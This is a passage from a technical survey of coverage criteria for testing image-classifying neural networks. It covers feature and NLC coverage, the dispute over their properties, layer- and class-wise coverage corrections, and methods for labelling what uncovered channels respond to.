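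### Features linked across layers

In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) summarise all the neurons of a layer in a few new quantities, which they call hidden features. This reduces the number of targets without selecting a subset of neurons. They argue that tests should cover features because single neurons have no clear meaning of their own.

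The method first records a layer's outputs on the training images, before the activation function. It then extracts features from these outputs, usually with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the outputs vary most from image to image. Each feature is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs, so if three neurons tend to rise and fall together, a single feature can represent all three. The alternative to PCA in the experiments is independent component analysis, which looks for features whose values are statistically independent of one another.

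The tester then divides each feature's range into intervals. These can have equal widths, contain equal numbers of training images, or be split at gaps in the distribution of training values. The tester can add an open interval at each end for values outside the training range, much as NBC does for single neurons.

Finally, the method links every feature in one layer to every feature in the next, forming a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with a table of probabilities for each one. The tables for the first layer give the probability that an image falls into each interval. The tables for later layers give that probability separately for each combination of intervals in the layer before. The method calculates these probabilities from the test images, so an entry near zero indicates an interval or combination of intervals that the tests rarely or never exercise.

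Berthier and colleagues define two measures on these tables. Feature coverage looks at each feature separately:

BFCov(T) = average over all features of (intervals with probability at least ε) / (intervals of the feature)

The tester chooses ε, a small probability. Averaging over the features of only one layer would give a value for that layer. This value is the closest counterpart to neuron coverage by layer, but it uses intervals of features instead of active channels.

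Feature-dependence coverage looks at the links between layers:

BFdCov(T) = average over features after the first layer of (covered entries) / (all entries in the feature's table)

Each entry pairs one interval of a feature with one combination of intervals in the previous layer, and counts as covered if its conditional probability is at least ε. Entries for intervals that the tests hardly ever reach also count as covered, so that these intervals lower only the feature coverage. The combined score is the product of the two measures.

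In the paper's example, three layers have two features each, and every feature has two intervals. The test images reach all the intervals, so feature coverage is 100%. Each feature in the second and third layers has a table with 2 × 4 = 8 entries, because each of its two intervals can occur with four combinations of intervals from the previous layer's two features. Two of the four tables have one zero entry each, which identifies a combination of intervals in adjacent layers that the tests miss. Feature-dependence coverage is therefore (8/8 + 8/8 + 7/8 + 7/8) / 4 = 15/16, or about 94%.

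These tables grow as quickly as the combinations in IDC. If a layer has ten features with five intervals each, every table in the next layer has 5¹⁰ (nearly 9.8 million) columns, one for each combination. Berthier and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and advise keeping the numbers of features and intervals small.

The method remains largely untested for photographs. Berthier and colleagues tried it on two small MNIST networks, each with one convolutional layer of eight channels, and targeted only the fully connected layers. They used a tool that generated images to raise coverage, running it 360 times for up to 100 steps each. Coverage rose in jumps separated by long plateaus, even while the tool was adding tests. The choice between the two statistical techniques made no visible difference. The researchers conclude that measures built on intervals can't reflect small improvements,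 because an image that moves closer to an empty interval without entering it leaves coverage unchanged.

In convolutional layers, the method treats every position in a channel's map as a separate neuron, so a feature can mix the pattern a channel responds to with where that pattern appears in the image. Reducing each map to one number before the analysis would avoid this mixing.

PCA can also discard rare concepts. Suppose an airplane channel outputs 10 on one image in a thousand and zero otherwise. Its variance, the average squared distance from its mean, is about 0.1. A texture channel that outputs 0 on half the images and 2 on the other half has a variance of 1, ten times as high, although its peak output is only a fifth of the airplane channel's. A tester who keeps only the few features with the most variance may therefore lose the airplane channel, as can happen when selecting neurons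 by total relevance.

### NeuraL Coverage

NeuraL Coverage (NLC), a criterion that Yuan and colleagues presented at a software-engineering conference in 2023, measures how widely the outputs of a whole layer spread over the test images. It uses no thresholds, intervals or selected neurons. Yuan and colleagues argue that thresholds discard most of the information in a neuron's output, and that the neurons of a layer work together and shouldn't be measured one by one. Their neuron totals for VGG16 and ResNet50 match a count of one neuron per convolutional channel plus one per fully connected unit.

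For a single channel, NLC is the variance of its output. For two channels i and j, the covariance measures how they vary together:

cov(i, j) = average over images of (r_i(x) − mean of r_i) × (r_j(x) − mean of r_j)

The covariance is positive if the channels tend to rise together, negative if one falls as the other rises, and zero if they have no linear relationship. The covariance of a channel with itself is its variance. For a layer with m channels, these values form a table with m rows and m columns, the covariance matrix. NLC ignores the signs, adds up all the entries and divides by the number of entries:

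NLC_l(T) = (1/m²) × Σ_i Σ_j |cov(i, j)|

The value for the network is the sum over its layers:

NLC(T) = Σ_l NLC_l(T)

The calculation took 4.4 seconds for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet50, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage. The software can process images in batches because it can combine the means and covariances of two batches without reprocessing the images.

To find out what the criteria respond to, Yuan and colleagues compared each ordinary test set with noisy copies of 100 of its images. One set of copies was as large as the test set, and another was ten times as large. They reasoned that a good criterion should rank the ordinary test set highest, since the copies contain little new content. The table shows, for a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, how much coverage each set added beyond what the training images reached.

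| Criterion | Test images | Noisy copies, ten times as many | Noisy copies, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 0.75 points | 2.10 points | 1.14 points |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 8.52 points | 28.37 points | 26.96 points |
| NLC | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

NLC ranked the sets as expected on all three image classifiers and both datasets. In the same comparison, neuron coverage and KMNC were higher for the noisy copies. A tester who relied on them could therefore raise coverage by adding noise to old images, without adding any new concepts.

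Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) question this ranking in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They point out that images which look alike to people can produce quite different outputs inside a network, so noisy copies may produce diverse activations. They compared the distribution of activation values for CIFAR-10 test images with that for noisy copies. On a standard measure of divergence, copies of 100 randomly chosen images differed from the full set by only 5.87 × 10⁻⁵, while copies of 100 images from a single cluster differed by 1.14 × 10⁻². The results of an experiment with planted defects were also inconsistent with a related ranking by Yuan and colleagues.

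Ranking the real images above the copies still seems right for finding missing concepts, because ten thousand different photographs should show more concepts than 100 photographs with added noise. The averaged activation values that Kim and colleagues compared may look similar even if a few rare concepts are missing.

NLC has a different weakness for this purpose. Because it adds up the covariances between channels, it can give a higher value to a test set in which two concepts always appear together than to one in which they appear independently. Suppose a wheel channel and a road channel each have a variance of 4. If wheels and roads appear independently in the test set, the covariance between the channels is zero and NLC is (4 + 4) / 4 = 2. If every image shows both or neither, the covariance can be as high as 4, which makes NLC (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) / 4 = 4.

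Kim and colleagues make a related objection with two three-channel layers. In the first layer, the first channel varies with the second and the second with the third. In the other layer, the first channel varies only with the third. The entries of each layer's matrix add up to 16, so NLC can't distinguish the layers. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which reflects the volume over which the outputs spread. It is 56 for the first layer and 48 for the second. In the wheel and road example, it would be 16 for the independent channels and 0 for the channels in perfect step.

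But the determinant would be hard to use in a late layer. If one channel gives the same output on every test image, the determinant is zero, whatever the other channels do. A layer of 512 channels would also need at least 513 images to have a determinant above zero. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the determinant takes longer to compute and wouldn't remove their more basic objections to NLC.

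### The dispute over order, bounds and layers

Kim and colleagues mainly object that NLC lacks properties that a coverage criterion should have. One is that adding tests should never lower coverage. Suppose two images produce outputs of +10 and −10 in a neuron. The mean is zero and the variance is (100 + 100) / 2 = 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, even though the larger test set still contains the original two images.

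Yuan and colleagues knew about this, so they update NLC only when a new batch raises it. That fix makes the result depend on the order of the images. If +10 and −10 come first, NLC is 100 and the software discards +5 and −5. If +5 and −5 come first, NLC is 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5.

To measure this effect in real networks, Kim and colleagues shuffled test sets 20 times and compared the highest and lowest NLC. On CIFAR-10, the lowest value was between 0.84% and 4.22% below the highest, depending on the network. On ImageNet the difference was larger, from 7.46% for ResNet50 to 10.42% for VGG16.

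Yuan and colleagues could reply that such differences are small compared with the ones NLC is meant to detect. For VGG16 on ImageNet, their real test images added 20,327.5 to the value from the training data, and the larger set of noisy copies added 413.5. A variation of 10% wouldn't change that ranking, but it could hide the effect of adding 50 images to a test set of 10,000, which is the kind of change a tester looking for missing concepts would make. A tester can remove the dependence on order by calculating the covariance for the whole test set at once, but then additional images can lower the value again.

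Kim and colleagues think a measure of volume might have both properties without using thresholds. For a single neuron, this could be the distance between its lowest and highest output. Outputs of +10 and −10 give a distance of 20, which stays the same if the neuron also outputs +5 and −5, whatever the order of the outputs. They warn that such measures could take a lot of computation for many neurons and be hard to express as a percentage.

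NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell from the value how much remains untested. On the same CIFAR-10 test images, NLC rose by 403.95 for VGG16 and by 0.61 for MobileNetV2, a smaller network. These figures don't show which network the images test more thoroughly. Kim and colleagues argue that a coverage criterion should set a finite list of goals so that developers know when to stop testing.

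Yuan and colleagues reasonably argue that a maximum can mislead, because tests can reach 100% on a coarse criterion without exploring everything the network does. With a threshold of 0.2, the CIFAR-10 training images alone cover every neuron of a ResNet, so neuron coverage can't guide further testing. They advise developers to raise NLC as high as they can, and suggest that when it stops rising, the tests have explored nearly all of the network's behaviour.

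That advice suits a program that generates images and keeps those that raise the value. Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could be useful there, and they call that part of the original study properly designed. The advice is less helpful to a person deciding which photographs to collect, because NLC provides only a number, without the list of idle channels that neuron coverage gives. A channel that stays at zero on 9,999 images and outputs 10 on one has a variance of only about 0.01, so if that one image were the first airplane in the test set, it would hardly change NLC. The tester could learn more from the matrix itself, by comparing each channel's variance on the test images with its variance on the training images.

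The most important objection to NLC for measuring by layer is that it adds all the layers together, and the last layer dominates the sum. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every case, so a large change in one of the middle layers would barely change the total. Dividing by m² corrects for the number of channels but not for the size of their outputs. If one layer's outputs are ten times as large as another's, its covariances are a hundred times as large.

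Yuan and colleagues set out to include every layer in NLC, and the imbalance between layers comes from the scale of the outputs, not from a judgement about which layers matter. Kim and colleagues consider a possible defence of the imbalance, that late layers carry the most meaningful information and so deserve more weight. Earlier studies often measured only the deepest layer for that reason. Yuan and colleagues could also point out that NLC calculates a value for each layer before adding them up, so the information about each layer is available.

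Kim and colleagues recommend reporting those values separately, just as tools for ordinary software report coverage for each file and function. Developers can then concentrate on the layers that interest them. If they need a single number, they should first put the layers on a common scale. For example, they could divide each channel's output by its standard deviation on the training images, leaving out channels that never vary.

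When coverage is reported by layer, a tester may no longer be able to say which of two test sets is better. Suppose one set covers 95% of block 3 and 60% of block 4, while another covers 85% and 75%. Neither is better in both blocks, so to choose between them the tester has to decide which block matters more. This applies equally to neuron coverage and NLC.

The drawback is small for a tester who is extending an existing test set. Under neuron coverage, adding images can't lower any layer's coverage, so the larger set is always at least as good as the smaller one. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend evaluating criteria on sequences of test sets in which each set contains the one before.

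### Choosing a criterion

Neuron coverage with each channel scaled by its own range remains the best starting point for finding missing concepts, because every idle channel gives the tester something specific to investigate. It does not detect untested combinations of channels, so a tester could follow up with pair coverage for a few channels of interest. The table lists the purposes each criterion suits.

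| Criterion | Value for each layer | Suitable purpose | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, scaled per channel | Yes | Finding channels that no test image activates | Ignores combinations |
| KMNC | Yes | Checking whether tests use a channel's full range | Noise can raise it |
| SNAC and NBC | Yes | Detecting inputs unlike the training data | A low value doesn't indicate a gap |
| TKNC | Yes | Finding channels that never dominate their layer | Overlooks channels with small outputs |
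| Pairs of channels, as in DeepCT | Yes | Finding two concepts that never appear together | Hundreds of thousands of targets in a late layer |
| Sign-sign coverage | For each pair of adjacent layers | Guiding tools that make small changes to images | Impractical for large networks |
| IDC | Yes, for m selected neurons | Checking how varied the combinations of major features are | May leave out channels for rare concepts |
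| Bayesian-network coverage | Yes, for feature coverage | Finding untested links between layers | Tried only on small digit classifiers |
| NLC | Yes, before the final sum | Guiding image generators and comparing very different test sets | No list of targets, no maximum |

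## Telling missing concepts from other causes of low coverage

In the worked example, coverage fell from 100% in the first block to 66.0% in the last. The test images may lack some of the concepts that the last block detects, but the same drop could occur because no image can activate some of the channels, the settings are too strict for that block, there are too few images, or a whole class is missing. If coverage falls with depth in every network, a tester can learn little about a particular test set from the drop.

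### Whether coverage falls with depth

The published results by layer don't show whether low coverage comes from missing concepts or other causes. Gerasimou and colleagues calculated IDC, which measures coverage of combinations of neuron values, separately for each layer of three digit classifiers. They selected four neurons per layer for LeNet-1 and LeNet-4, and apparently six for LeNet-5. Coverage was mostly higher in deeper layers.

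| | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 35.3% | 33.9% | 12.5% |
| Second convolutional layer | 76.2% | 81.6% | 31.0% |
| First fully connected layer | – | 86.0% | 37.0% |
| Second fully connected layer | – | – | 35.8% |

Gerasimou and colleagues interpret the rise as confirmation that deeper layers extract more meaningful features, but the percentages aren't comparable across layers. The tool selects different neurons in each layer and chooses the number of clusters separately for every neuron. Four neurons with two clusters each have 16 combinations, while four with three clusters each have 81, so covering 14 combinations gives 87.5% in the first case and covering 27 gives only 33.3% in the second. These percentages are close to the highest and lowest values for LeNet-4, so differences in the number of clusters could account for the whole rise.

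The researchers then added images that they call "semantically diverse", which were the noisy copies from their earlier experiment, and measured coverage again. It rose in every layer, and on LeNet-5 the increase grew from 3.1 percentage points in the first layer to 7.6 in the last. Because a 3 with noise on 15 of its 784 pixels is still a 3, these increases don't show how any layer responds to new concepts.

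Li and colleagues measured lower neuron coverage for VGG19 (41.5%) than for the shallower VGG11 (48.2%) at a threshold of 0.75. But these figures pool all the layers, so the additional inactive neurons could be anywhere in the network.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, compared single layers using a different kind of measure. Surprise adequacy is how much a network's activations on a new image differ from its activations on the training images. The tester records the outputs of the chosen neurons as a list, called the activation trace, and calculates the surprise in one of two ways.

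The distance-based version works only for classifiers. If the network classifies image x as a cat, the tester finds the training image a, also classified as a cat, whose trace is closest to that of x. The tester then finds the training image b, classified as anything else, whose trace is closest to that of a:

DSA(x) = distance(x, a) / distance(a, b)

If x is at a distance of 3 from a, and a is at a distance of 6 from b, the surprise is 0.5. The likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces surround the new one and takes the negative logarithm of that density, f:

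LSA(x) = −log f(x)

A density of 0.01 gives a surprise of about 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives about 9.2. To measure a whole test set, Kim, Feldt and Yoo divide the range of surprise values from zero to a chosen upper limit into equal intervals. Surprise coverage is the share of intervals that at least one test image falls into. A test set needs both ordinary and unusual images to reach high coverage, but a low value doesn't show which channels were idle.

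The original calculation was slow because it compared every test image with many training images. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) cut the time by up to 97% and reproduced some of the original results on MNIST.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo calculated surprise coverage for only one layer of each network, but they compared layers by how well surprise separates adversarial images from ordinary ones. The table gives the results of that comparison for a 12-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Each column shows one method of making adversarial images, labeled with its usual abbreviation. A score of 100% means perfect separation, and guessing would score 50%.

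| | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based, first layer | 65.0% | 62.3% | 61.6% | 73.9% | 79.1% |
| Distance-based, last layer | 70.4% | 70.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Likelihood-based, first layer | 72.9% | 61.6% | 63.3% | 76.9% | 74.0% |
| Likelihood-based, last layer | 59.3% | 52.7% | 99.6% | 73.3% | 62.2% |

The distance-based scores are higher in the last layer for all five methods, while the likelihood-based scores are lower for four of them. On a digit classifier, the likelihood-based score for C&W images fell from 99.5% in the first layer to 38.0% in the last hidden layer, where the adversarial images were less surprising than the ordinary ones. So the trend with depth can depend on the measure, even for the same network and images. These scores are for images made to deceive the network, so they don't measure how many channels an ordinary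 test set leaves idle.

Counts of zero outputs are more direct evidence. *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) reports that roughly 50% to 95% of ReLU outputs are zero in networks such as LeNet and AlexNet. According to *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017), later convolutional layers generally have more zeros than earlier ones, possibly because their channels respond only to certain classes.

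But many zeros on each image don't necessarily mean low coverage over a whole test set. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), which examined mainly transformers, points out that different inputs may activate different neurons. In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024), the layers with the fewest active units on each token (a piece of text) were often the ones that used the most units over a whole batch. A late convolutional layer might likewise have few active channels on any one photograph and still reach high coverage over a large collection. The more rarely the channels are active, the larger the collection has to be.

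### How many images a rare channel needs

Suppose a channel is active on a share p of all images. A randomly chosen image leaves it idle with probability 1 − p, so n independently chosen images all leave it idle with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that they cover the channel is therefore

P(covered) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how quickly this probability rises with the number of images.

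| Share of images that activate the channel | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If each channel in an early layer is active on 10% of images and each channel in a late layer on 0.1%, then 100 random photographs will cover almost all of the early layer but only about a tenth of the late one. The coverage profile will fall steeply even though the photographs were chosen without bias. Many concepts really are missing from such a small set, but the tester can fix this by adding more random images rather than searching for particular ones. For a 95% chance of covering a channel that is active on a fraction p of images, the tester needs about 3/p random images, which is about 3,000 for a channel in the late layer.

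To find the coverage that a random test set of size n should reach in a layer, the tester can estimate p for each channel from the reference set and average the probabilities:

expected Cov_l = (1 / |C_l|) × Σ_c [1 − (1 − p_c)ⁿ]

Here p_c is the share of reference images that activate channel c. It is simpler to draw several random sets of n reference images and measure their coverage with the same settings, which also shows how much coverage varies by chance. If the test set's coverage lies within the range of the random sets, its size is enough to explain the low value. If it is far below that range, the test images probably differ systematically from the reference images. If possible, the tester should draw the random sets from images the network wasn't trained on, since it may respond more strongly to its training images.

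The random sets must have the same number of images as the test set. Yuan and colleagues concluded from their experiments with noisy copies that the older criteria respond more to the number of images than to their diversity. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. A thousand consecutive video frames of a single street could cover fewer channels than 20 unrelated photographs.

### Channels that no reference image activates

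Some channels stay idle however many images the tester adds. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found such channels in trained networks that use ReLU and batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel's values. If a channel's values are below zero on every image, ReLU sets them all to zero. The paper attributes the idle channels to regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small during training, and the effect disappeared without it. In VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, the effect was strong enough to remove 70% to 80% of the filters. If 75% of a layer's channels are always idle, no test set can raise its coverage above 25%.

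Inactive units can be common in early layers as well as late ones. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* reports that, in the transformers it examined, units that stayed inactive over a whole batch were particularly common in the first layer. A tester therefore can't use a standard correction for depth and has to check each layer.

Some of the neurons that Usman and colleagues counted as uncovered at a threshold of zero may be permanently inactive. LeNet-4's coverage was 90.58%, which means 13 of its 138 neurons stayed idle. Usman and colleagues also tested TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line. Its coverage on 7,386 images was 67.65%, which means 11 of its 34 neurons stayed idle.

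Those 11 neurons probably aren't idle because there are too few test images. If a neuron is active on one image in a thousand, 7,386 independent images have a more than 99.9% chance of activating it. But the runway images come from a simulator and may be too similar, which is how Usman and colleagues explain the network's low KMNC. Running the 51,462 training images through the network would help show why the neurons are idle. If the training images activate a neuron, it isn't permanently inactive, so the test images must lack something that activates it.

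A tester can apply the same check to every layer and leave out the channels that the reference set can't activate:

corrected Cov_l(T) = (reachable channels that T covers) / (reachable channels in layer l)

A channel is reachable if at least one reference image activates it above the threshold. Unreachable channels resemble coverage goals in ordinary software that no input can satisfy. Such goals are one reason full coverage of a program is rarely practical, as Kim and colleagues note in their critique of NLC.

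Suppose the training images in the worked example activate 64, 128, 250 and 462 channels in the four blocks, including every channel that the tests cover. A channel that the test images leave idle is then a gap if the training images activate it, and unreachable if they don't.

| | Channels | Reachable | Covered | Unreachable | Gaps | Original coverage | Corrected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
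| Block 1 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Block 2 | 128 | 128 | 126 | 0 | 2 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| Block 3 | 256 | 250 | 230 | 6 | 20 | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| Block 4 | 512 | 462 | 338 | 50 | 124 | 66.0% | 73.2% |
| All blocks | 960 | 904 | 758 | 56 | 146 | 79.0% | 83.8% |

Of the 174 idle channels in block 4, 50 are unreachable and 124 are gaps. Excluding the unreachable channels raises the block's coverage to 73.2%, still well below that of the other blocks, so they explain only part of the drop.

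Which channels count as unreachable depends on the scaling. In the example, the tester scales each channel by its own range on the training images, so any channel whose output varies reaches a scaled value of 1 on at least one of them. The 50 unreachable channels must therefore each have a constant output on those images, most likely zero. If the tester had scaled within each layer instead, channels with small outputs might also count as unreachable, even though they respond to a concept.

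Replacing the highest value with the 99.9th percentile can cause a different error. If a channel responds to airplanes and is active on only 40 of 50,000 training images, its 99.9th percentile is zero, the same as its lowest value. The channel would then appear constant, and the tester would wrongly discard it as unreachable. Using the true highest value to decide whether a channel is constant is safer, even if a percentile sets the scale.

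An unreachable channel may also respond to something that the reference set lacks. Developers often train a network on a large collection of photographs, then train it further on a smaller, specialised one. A channel that responds to dogs could survive the further training and stay inactive on every image in a reference set of street scenes. If dogs may appear in the images that the finished system will process, the tester should check the unreachable channels against a broader collection before leaving them out.

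### Thresholds, scale and the unit of counting

Some of the 124 gaps are better evidence of a missing concept than others. If a channel's highest scaled value on the test set is 0.48, just below the threshold of 0.5, the test images may show its concept at a small size or partly hidden. If the highest value is 0.05, the images probably contain nothing that the channel responds to. Sorting the gaps in ascending order of this value puts the most convincing ones first.

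The random sets also help identify settings that are too strict for a block, because the tester measures them with the same threshold and scaling. Suppose random sets of the same size as the test set cover about 440 of block 4's 462 reachable channels. Chance and strict settings together would then account for about 22 of the test set's 124 gaps, leaving roughly 100 that need another explanation. If the random sets covered only about 340 channels, the test set's coverage of 338 would not be unusually low.

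Counting each position in a map as a separate neuron can also make a late layer look poorly tested. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) lists 16,384 neurons for the first layer of ResNet20 and 4,096 for the last. These totals match a count by position, with 16 maps of 32 by 32 values in the first layer and 64 maps of 8 by 8 in the last. Counted this way, the last layer has a quarter as many neurons as the first, even though it has four times as many channels.

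If a channel detects wheels, the top-left position in its map activates only when a wheel appears in that part of the picture. A test set full of cars could leave that position inactive because the wheels are always near the bottom. Recounting coverage using the maximum of each map shows whether the whole channel is inactive or only some of its positions.

### Comparing coverage class by class

Channels in late layers may also be idle because the test set has few or no images of a particular class. A tester who deliberately limits a test to streets and kitchens should expect low coverage of the channels that respond to ski resorts.

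Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, plotted the output of every neuron in LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 on 1,000 MNIST test images, with 100 chosen randomly for each digit and the results sorted by digit. The plots show clear bands because images of the same digit produce similar outputs on the same neurons. No single image came close to activating all the neurons. Pu and colleagues conclude that blindly trying to raise neuron coverage is unreasonable, since an image's class largely determines which neurons it activates. The bands are also a reason to check that a set of images includes every class.

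The plots give only a visual impression, but they agree with the overlap counts by Pei and colleagues, who found that even images of different digits shared about 55% of their active neurons. Neither experiment used photographs, whose classes may overlap more or less than digits do.

If each class activates a fairly stable group of channels, a tester can measure coverage separately for each class and layer:

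Cov_{l,k}(T) = (channels in R_{l,k} that test images of class k cover) / |R_{l,k}|

Here R_{l,k} is the set of channels in layer l that at least 5% of the reference images of class k activate. The 5% threshold excludes channels that a small test set would probably miss by chance. Fifty random images of a class have a 92% chance of covering a channel that is active on 5% of that class's images, but only a 39% chance if the channel is active on 1%. With fewer than 50 images per class, the tester would need a higher threshold.

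The next table shows invented results for four classes of a scene classifier.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfield | 100% | 99% | 94% | 52% |
| Street | 100% | 98% | 95% | 89% |
| Ski resort | 100% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Kitchen | 71% | 64% | 58% | 49% |

Airfield and kitchen have similar coverage in block 4 but probably need different remedies. The airfield images cover the early blocks well, so they seem to have ordinary colours and textures but lack some of the objects found at airfields. If the training images of airfields regularly activate 150 channels in block 4, the test images cover 78 of them, leaving 72 to investigate. These could include the airplane channel if the tester chose images of empty runways.

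The kitchen images have low coverage even in block 1, where missing objects should make little difference. The images may be near-duplicates, very dark, or prepared differently from the training images. The tester should look at them before investigating individual channels.

Separate values for each class can also reveal gaps that a layer profile misses. Suppose the ski resort images activate the snow channel, but none of the street images shows snow. The snow channel counts as covered in the profile for the whole test set, but as idle in the street row if at least 5% of the training images of streets activate it. The tester then knows to add images of snowy streets, which matter if the network relies on dark road surfaces to recognise a street.

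If coverage in block 4 is low for every class, and random reference images give much higher coverage, the test set may lack something that many classes share. For example, all the test photographs might come from the same sunny week, while the training photographs include rain, fog and night scenes.

### What full coverage leaves open

Even a test set that covers all 462 reachable channels in block 4 can lack important concepts, most seriously those the network never learned. If the training photographs included no wheelchairs, the network probably has no channel that responds to them, so leaving wheelchairs out of the test set wouldn't lower coverage. Correcting for unreachable channels doesn't help, because it relies on the same training images. To find such omissions, the tester needs a list of concepts from another source, such as a description of where people will use the system.

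A test set can also reach full coverage and still leave combinations of concepts untested, such as the red-nosed clown. Coverage values for each class can reveal a few of these combinations, such as snow on streets, but only when one of the two concepts is a class.

A covered channel also does not prove that the test set contains the concept the channel usually responds to. Some channels respond to several unrelated concepts, and a bird with outstretched wings might activate the airplane channel above the threshold. One such image could hide the absence of airplanes from the test set, unless the tester also checks how many images activate each channel.

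An idle channel can also be misleading because networks often have many channels for similar things. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, counted 146 "dog" channels. If a test set activates 140 of them and leaves six idle, it almost certainly contains dogs and may lack only a particular breed or pose. If all 146 are idle, it most likely contains no dogs. A tester can make this comparison only after identifying which channels respond to the same concept.

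## Finding out what an uncovered channel responds to

In the worked example, block 4 still has 124 gaps, which are channels that training images activate but test images don't. The tester knows these channels only by number, such as channel 317, and needs to find out what they respond to in order to decide which photographs to add.

### Looking at the reference images

The simplest method is to sort the reference images by the channel's value, take the top 30 or so, and highlight the regions where the activation map is high. If the highlighted regions coincide with airplanes, "airplane" is a reasonable first guess.

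The highlighting matters because different objects often appear in the same image. For example, most photographs of airplanes on the ground also show tarmac and sky, and the channel could be responding to either of those rather than the airplane. Dreyer and colleagues crop each image to the part that contributes to the channel's output, and discard anything that contributes less than 1% of the highest value.

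People can still read too much into a set of pictures. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, people described one conv4 channel as a "windows" detector, while Bau and colleagues' software matched it to a chequered texture. If the software is right, a photograph of a chessboard would cover the channel as well as a photograph of a window would. A second group of raters accepted 76% to 83% of the human descriptions in the first four layers and 91% in conv5.

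The top images also show only the upper end of the channel's range. Oikarinen and Weng (2022) warn in *CLIP-Dissect* that some channels may respond to different things at different levels of activation. With a coverage threshold of 0.5, the tester should therefore also look at images that score just above 0.5, since one such image is enough to cover the channel.

Another option is to generate a picture for the channel with activation maximisation, which starts from random pixels and repeatedly changes each one in the direction that raises the channel's output. But Qin and colleagues note that these pictures tend to become unrealistic and hard to interpret in deeper layers, where most of the gaps are. Real photographs are more useful here, because they also show the tester what kind of image would fill the gap.

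### Matching channels to annotated regions

Looking through 30 images for each of 124 channels takes time, and different people may choose different names. Network Dissection automates the comparison, using the annotated images of the Broden dataset:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's activation maps.
2. Find the value T that only 0.5% of the channel's outputs exceed, counting every position in every map.
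3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image's annotations and mark the region where it reaches T.
4. Compare this region with the annotated region of every concept, and keep the concept with the greatest overlap.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

Here M_k(x) is the region of image x where channel k is active, L_c(x) is the region annotated with concept c, and the sums run over the images. Bau and colleagues count a channel as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. Suppose a channel is active on 10,000 pixels, airplanes occupy 30,000, and the two regions share 2,000. The IoU is 2,000 / 38,000, or 0.053, so the channel counts as an airplane detector even though 80% of its active area lies outside airplanes.

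Among the AlexNet channels with a confirmed human description, human raters accepted 37% of Network Dissection's labels in conv1 and 71% in conv5. Bau and colleagues attribute the lower rate in conv1 to Broden's limited choice of colours and textures.

The main restriction is the need for pixel-level annotation, as *CoSy* (2024), a work on evaluating descriptions of neurons, also notes. Zhou and colleagues point out that a channel will score poorly if it responds clearly to something that Broden doesn't include. So a channel without a label may still respond to a nameable concept.

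### Matching channels to words

CLIP-Dissect needs no annotated images. It relies on CLIP, a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. The tester supplies unlabelled images and a list of candidate words, such as the 20,000 most common in English. Oikarinen and Weng, who use "neuron" for a whole channel, describe three steps:

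1. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, by multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products.
2. The network under test processes the same images, and the software averages each of the channel's maps to get one value per image.
3. The software chooses the word whose scores best match the channel's values.

The measure of agreement in step 3 makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output units of a ResNet-50, where the right answer is the name of the class. Cosine similarity, a standard way to compare two lists of numbers, found the right name for 15.9% of the units. Their preferred measure, SoftWPMI, found it for 95%. In its simpler form the measure is

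score(t, k) = log p(t | B_k) − λ log p(t)

B_k is the set of images that activate channel k most, and p(t | B_k) is CLIP's estimate of the probability that word t fits all of them. The second term lowers the score of words that fit the top images of most channels, and λ controls the size of this penalty. SoftWPMI replaces the fixed set B_k with the top 100 images, weighted by rank.

Labels for hidden channels are less reliable than one would expect from the 95%. In an evaluation of 500 randomly chosen hidden channels, the label was a good match for 65.5%. At that rate, about 43 of the 124 gaps would get a poor label. The method also ignores where in the image a channel is active, which makes colours and textures harder to identify, and it may fail on subjects that CLIP handles poorly, such as astronomical images. If the tester measures coverage with the maximum of each map, it makes sense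 to use the maximum in step 2 as well. Otherwise the label may describe large textures even though a small object covers the channel.

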